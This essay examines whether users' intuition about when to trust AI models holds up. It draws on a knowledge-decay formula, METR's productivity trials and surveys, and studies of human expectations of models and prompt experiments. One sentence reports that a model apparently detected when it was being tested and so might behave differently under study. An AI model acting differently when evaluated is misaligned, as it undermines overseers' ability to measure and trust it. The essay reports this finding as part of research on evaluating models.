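Let *g* be the share of what is left to learn that a user picks up during one model's life, and *f* the share of her knowledge that still holds for its successor. Over many releases, the share she knows just before each replacement settles at

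$$K=\frac{g}{1-f(1-g)}$$

Suppose she learns half of what she doesn't yet know between releases. If 90% of her knowledge carries over, she knows about 91% before each release and 82% just after it. If only 30% carries over, she knows about 59% before and 18% after. Nothing about a release would make her less confident, even though she knows less. The formula is a simplification, but it shows how heavily the value of long experience depends on *f*, which nobody has measured.

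Some of what experts learn, such as the habit of looking up references, stays useful, but knowledge of what models can't do seems to go out of date. In an interview with the AI company Sana Labs, Mollick said that going back and forth with a chatbot made sense when models made many mistakes and needed close watching, and that people should use models differently when they can work independently for hours. An expert who learned on the earlier models could now waste time supervising steps that no longer need it.

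In July 2024, Willison quoted a sensible remedy from Mollick, who suggests keeping an "impossibility list" of tasks that current models fail at and trying them again on each new model. This is a written rule that a beginner could follow.

### The developers who thought they were faster

METR tested experienced developers' judgement in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Between February and June 2025, 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, though they had expected it to shorten their work by 24% and believed afterwards that it had done so by 20%.

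The models in that trial are long out of date, so the slowdown is a finding about past models, but the gap of 39 percentage points between what the developers believed and what was measured is still instructive. They got quick feedback on whether their code worked, but even years of practice wouldn't have shown them whether AI saved time, because nobody does the same task both with and without it.

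Willison (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a blog post named after the study, suggested that the developers were still learning to work with AI and that the learning curve is steep. METR's data hint at this, since the one developer with more than 50 hours' experience of the main tool did get faster, but one person is very little evidence. Even if Willison is right that practice helps, the other developers didn't notice that they were still at the slow stage.

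METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

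Both later intervals include zero effect. METR also considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20. The trial therefore missed the people and tasks with the largest expected gains, and METR thinks its estimates are probably too low. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may also have discouraged people from taking part.

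This is a problem for intuition too, because developers who never work without AI forget how long things used to take. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a 2026 blog post, still calls the first trial the best evidence available and says it probably can't be repeated.

In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When respondents were asked about the value of their work instead of its speed, the median gains they reported were between 1.4 and 2 times. People can work much faster on tasks that matter little, such as building a handsome dashboard for data they would otherwise have put in a simple chart. METR's researchers examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. They could see the public work of two, and were confident that both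 had overstated their gains.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR suspects this is because they knew about the earlier trial and corrected for it, though they may have overcorrected or may do different work from the other groups. If METR's explanation is right, a published measurement improved the experts' judgement where daily experience hadn't.

METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) gave every participant AI, which avoids the problem of people who won't work without it. Participants were randomly assigned Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and had eight hours to speed up a program for training a model. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight. The study covers a single task and can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. But it took only days to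 measure the difference between the two models, and it did so without asking anyone which one felt better.

### Guessing from examples

Most people form their expectations of a model by seeing it succeed or fail a few times and guessing what else it can do. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected about 19,000 examples, across 79 kinds of task, of how people's expectations about one question change after they see the answer to another. The guesses were consistent enough for a program to predict, but the models' performance did not match these patterns. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people would choose to give them.

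An invented example shows how this can happen. A weak model can answer 50 of 100 questions, and its failures are so obvious that the user gives it only 50 questions, of which it gets 48 right. A strong model can answer 85. Its user, having seen it solve some very hard problems, gives it all 100 and gets 15 wrong answers. If each right answer is worth 1 and each wrong one costs *L*, the weak model is the better choice when

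$$48-2L>85-15L$$

which holds once a mistake costs about three times as much as a right answer gains. If a mistake costs 5, the weak model is worth 38 to its user and the strong one only 10.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, offer a reason for the mismatch. They found that people judge an AI system by how hard a task would be for a human. When a system fails at something people find easy, they conclude that it is bad at most things, and when it succeeds at something people find hard, they conclude that it is good at most things. This is a sensible way to judge a new colleague, but it works poorly for a system with uneven abilities. They suggest that making AI seem more human could encourage the mistake.

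Neither study tested people with years of practice, who may have learned to stop making these inferences. That could be some of what experts call instinct. If so, a teacher could pass on a useful part of it in one sentence, by telling beginners that success at a hard task doesn't guarantee success at an easier one.

### What else can guide use

Even if expert intuition were excellent, the word "only" would be wrong, because people have at least three other ways to find out what a model does.

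People who use opaque systems can run experiments on prompts. Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, argue that researchers wrongly dismiss this as a dark art. They distinguish prompt engineering, which means adjusting a prompt until it works for one purpose, from prompt science, which means making claims about a model that a test could refute.

In one example, McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4 on simple ciphers that shift each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 3, A becomes D. GPT-4 handled shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, far better than other shifts. It could also decode a message in a cipher that it had trouble encoding. After months of use, someone might have sensed that the model was erratic with ciphers, but the experiment showed which shifts to trust and pointed to a likely cause.

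Experiments can also support advice that sounds like superstition. *Some thoughts on LLM coding*, a sceptical programmer's essay, cites published research showing that some models answer better if the user pastes the whole prompt in twice. A model processes each token using only the ones before it, so repeating the prompt lets it use the end of the first copy while processing the beginning of the second. Models that write out their reasoning often restate the question anyway, which gives them some of the same benefit.

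Holtzman and Tan overstate their case when they write that LLMs don't suffer from observer effects, which are changes in behaviour caused by being studied. Anthropic found signs that Claude Opus 4.6 detected when it was being tested, so a model may behave differently in an experiment than in ordinary use. Mitchell notes in The Yale Review that psychologists who study babies and animals spend years learning to design control experiments for subjects that can't explain themselves, and that AI researchers generally haven't adopted the same rigour.

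Users can also test models on their own work, as Hong did at Epoch AI by comparing six models on tasks from its office. A copywriter could keep 30 old briefs with the drafts her clients accepted, run each new model on the same briefs, and score the results without knowing which model wrote each one. This takes an afternoon or two per release and doesn't rely on her memory of the previous model.

Her scores would still depend on her judgement of good writing. Automatic scoring can miss what an expert sees. METR reported in March 2026 that maintainers, the people responsible for a software project, would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed a standard set of automated tests. This is good evidence for expert judgement, but the maintainers were judging the code itself, which didn't require any intuition about the model that wrote it.

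People can also check the output itself. The volunteers who verified the Riemann proof did not need to judge when to trust Claude, because Lean checks whether a proof is valid regardless of who wrote it. Few kinds of work can be checked so reliably. Mollick observes that checking a model's work sometimes takes far less time than doing the work and sometimes far more, and he expects people to settle more often for results that are useful enough. Intuition is appropriate when the work is too long to check in full and someone has to decide which parts to look at first.

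### Alchemy

Machine learning researchers had a version of this argument before chatbots were common. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, then at Google, accepted an award at NIPS, the field's largest conference, for a paper he and Benjamin Recht had published ten years earlier. In his speech, he said that machine learning had become alchemy. He granted that alchemy had produced useful results in metallurgy, glass-making and medicine, but alchemists also believed they could turn cheap metals into gold. Rahimi thought alchemy was good enough for a photo-sharing service but not for systems that affect health care or public debate.

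Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI research, replied online that the comparison was insulting and wrong. He wrote that engineers have usually built things before anyone could explain them. The telescope came before the theory of optics, and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He also recalled that researchers had abandoned working neural networks for more than a decade because theory couldn't guarantee their success.

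LeCun's history is a good argument against asking people to stop using LLMs until they understand them. It gives less support to relying on intuition, because engineers who built steam engines without thermodynamics could still measure how much coal an engine burned and how much water it pumped, and they compared designs. Rahimi asked for simple experiments as well as simple theorems. The kind of experiment Holtzman and Tan recommend would meet some of his demand without contradicting LeCun, because it can show what a system does before anybody knows why.

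### Experts and everyone else

Polanyi thought that people pass on tacit knowledge mainly through apprenticeship. "To learn by example is to submit to authority," he wrote. The apprentice copies a master whose methods neither of them can fully explain.

An expert who "just knows" when to trust a model poses much the same problem as the model for a manager who hasn't trained under the expert. Both may give good answers, but neither can show her reliable reasons for them. If she hires the expert because she can't judge the model, she has to judge the expert instead. The magical framing in Mollick's description of models as wizards then shifts to the person who seems able to handle them.

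People accept intuitive judgement from doctors and pilots, but examiners test them, and hospitals and airlines keep records of what goes wrong. People who sell advice about AI rarely face similar checks. The essay on LLM coding recommends treating any tip without published data behind it as hearsay. It adds that many tips describe the quirks of one old model as if they applied to all models. Requiring published data is harsh on careful practitioners, but newcomers can't easily tell them from the rest.

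A firm could test an expert's intuition without asking her to explain it. Before running a new model on 100 of the firm's own tasks, it could have her and several beginners write down which ones the model will do acceptably. Suppose the expert is right about 75 and a typical beginner about 55. Between two people of equal skill, chance would typically produce a difference of 6 or 7, so a difference of 20 would be good evidence that she knows something the beginners don't. Researchers could also use her predictions, as they used the nurses' cases, to start working out which cues she relies on. If she did no better than the beginners, the firm would not need to pay for her advice.

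Expertise in the subject is harder to replace, and the use of AI may reduce the supply of it. Mollick warns that each time people hand work to AI, they lose a chance to develop the judgement they need to evaluate it. The essay on LLM coding quotes Anthropic research which found that using AI impaired people's understanding of concepts and ability to read and debug code. The essay questions the study's design and treats it as one piece of evidence. If the effect is real, a law firm that wants its partners to be able to spot a misused precedent in ten years may have to make its trainees write some briefs without AI now, although the work will take longer.
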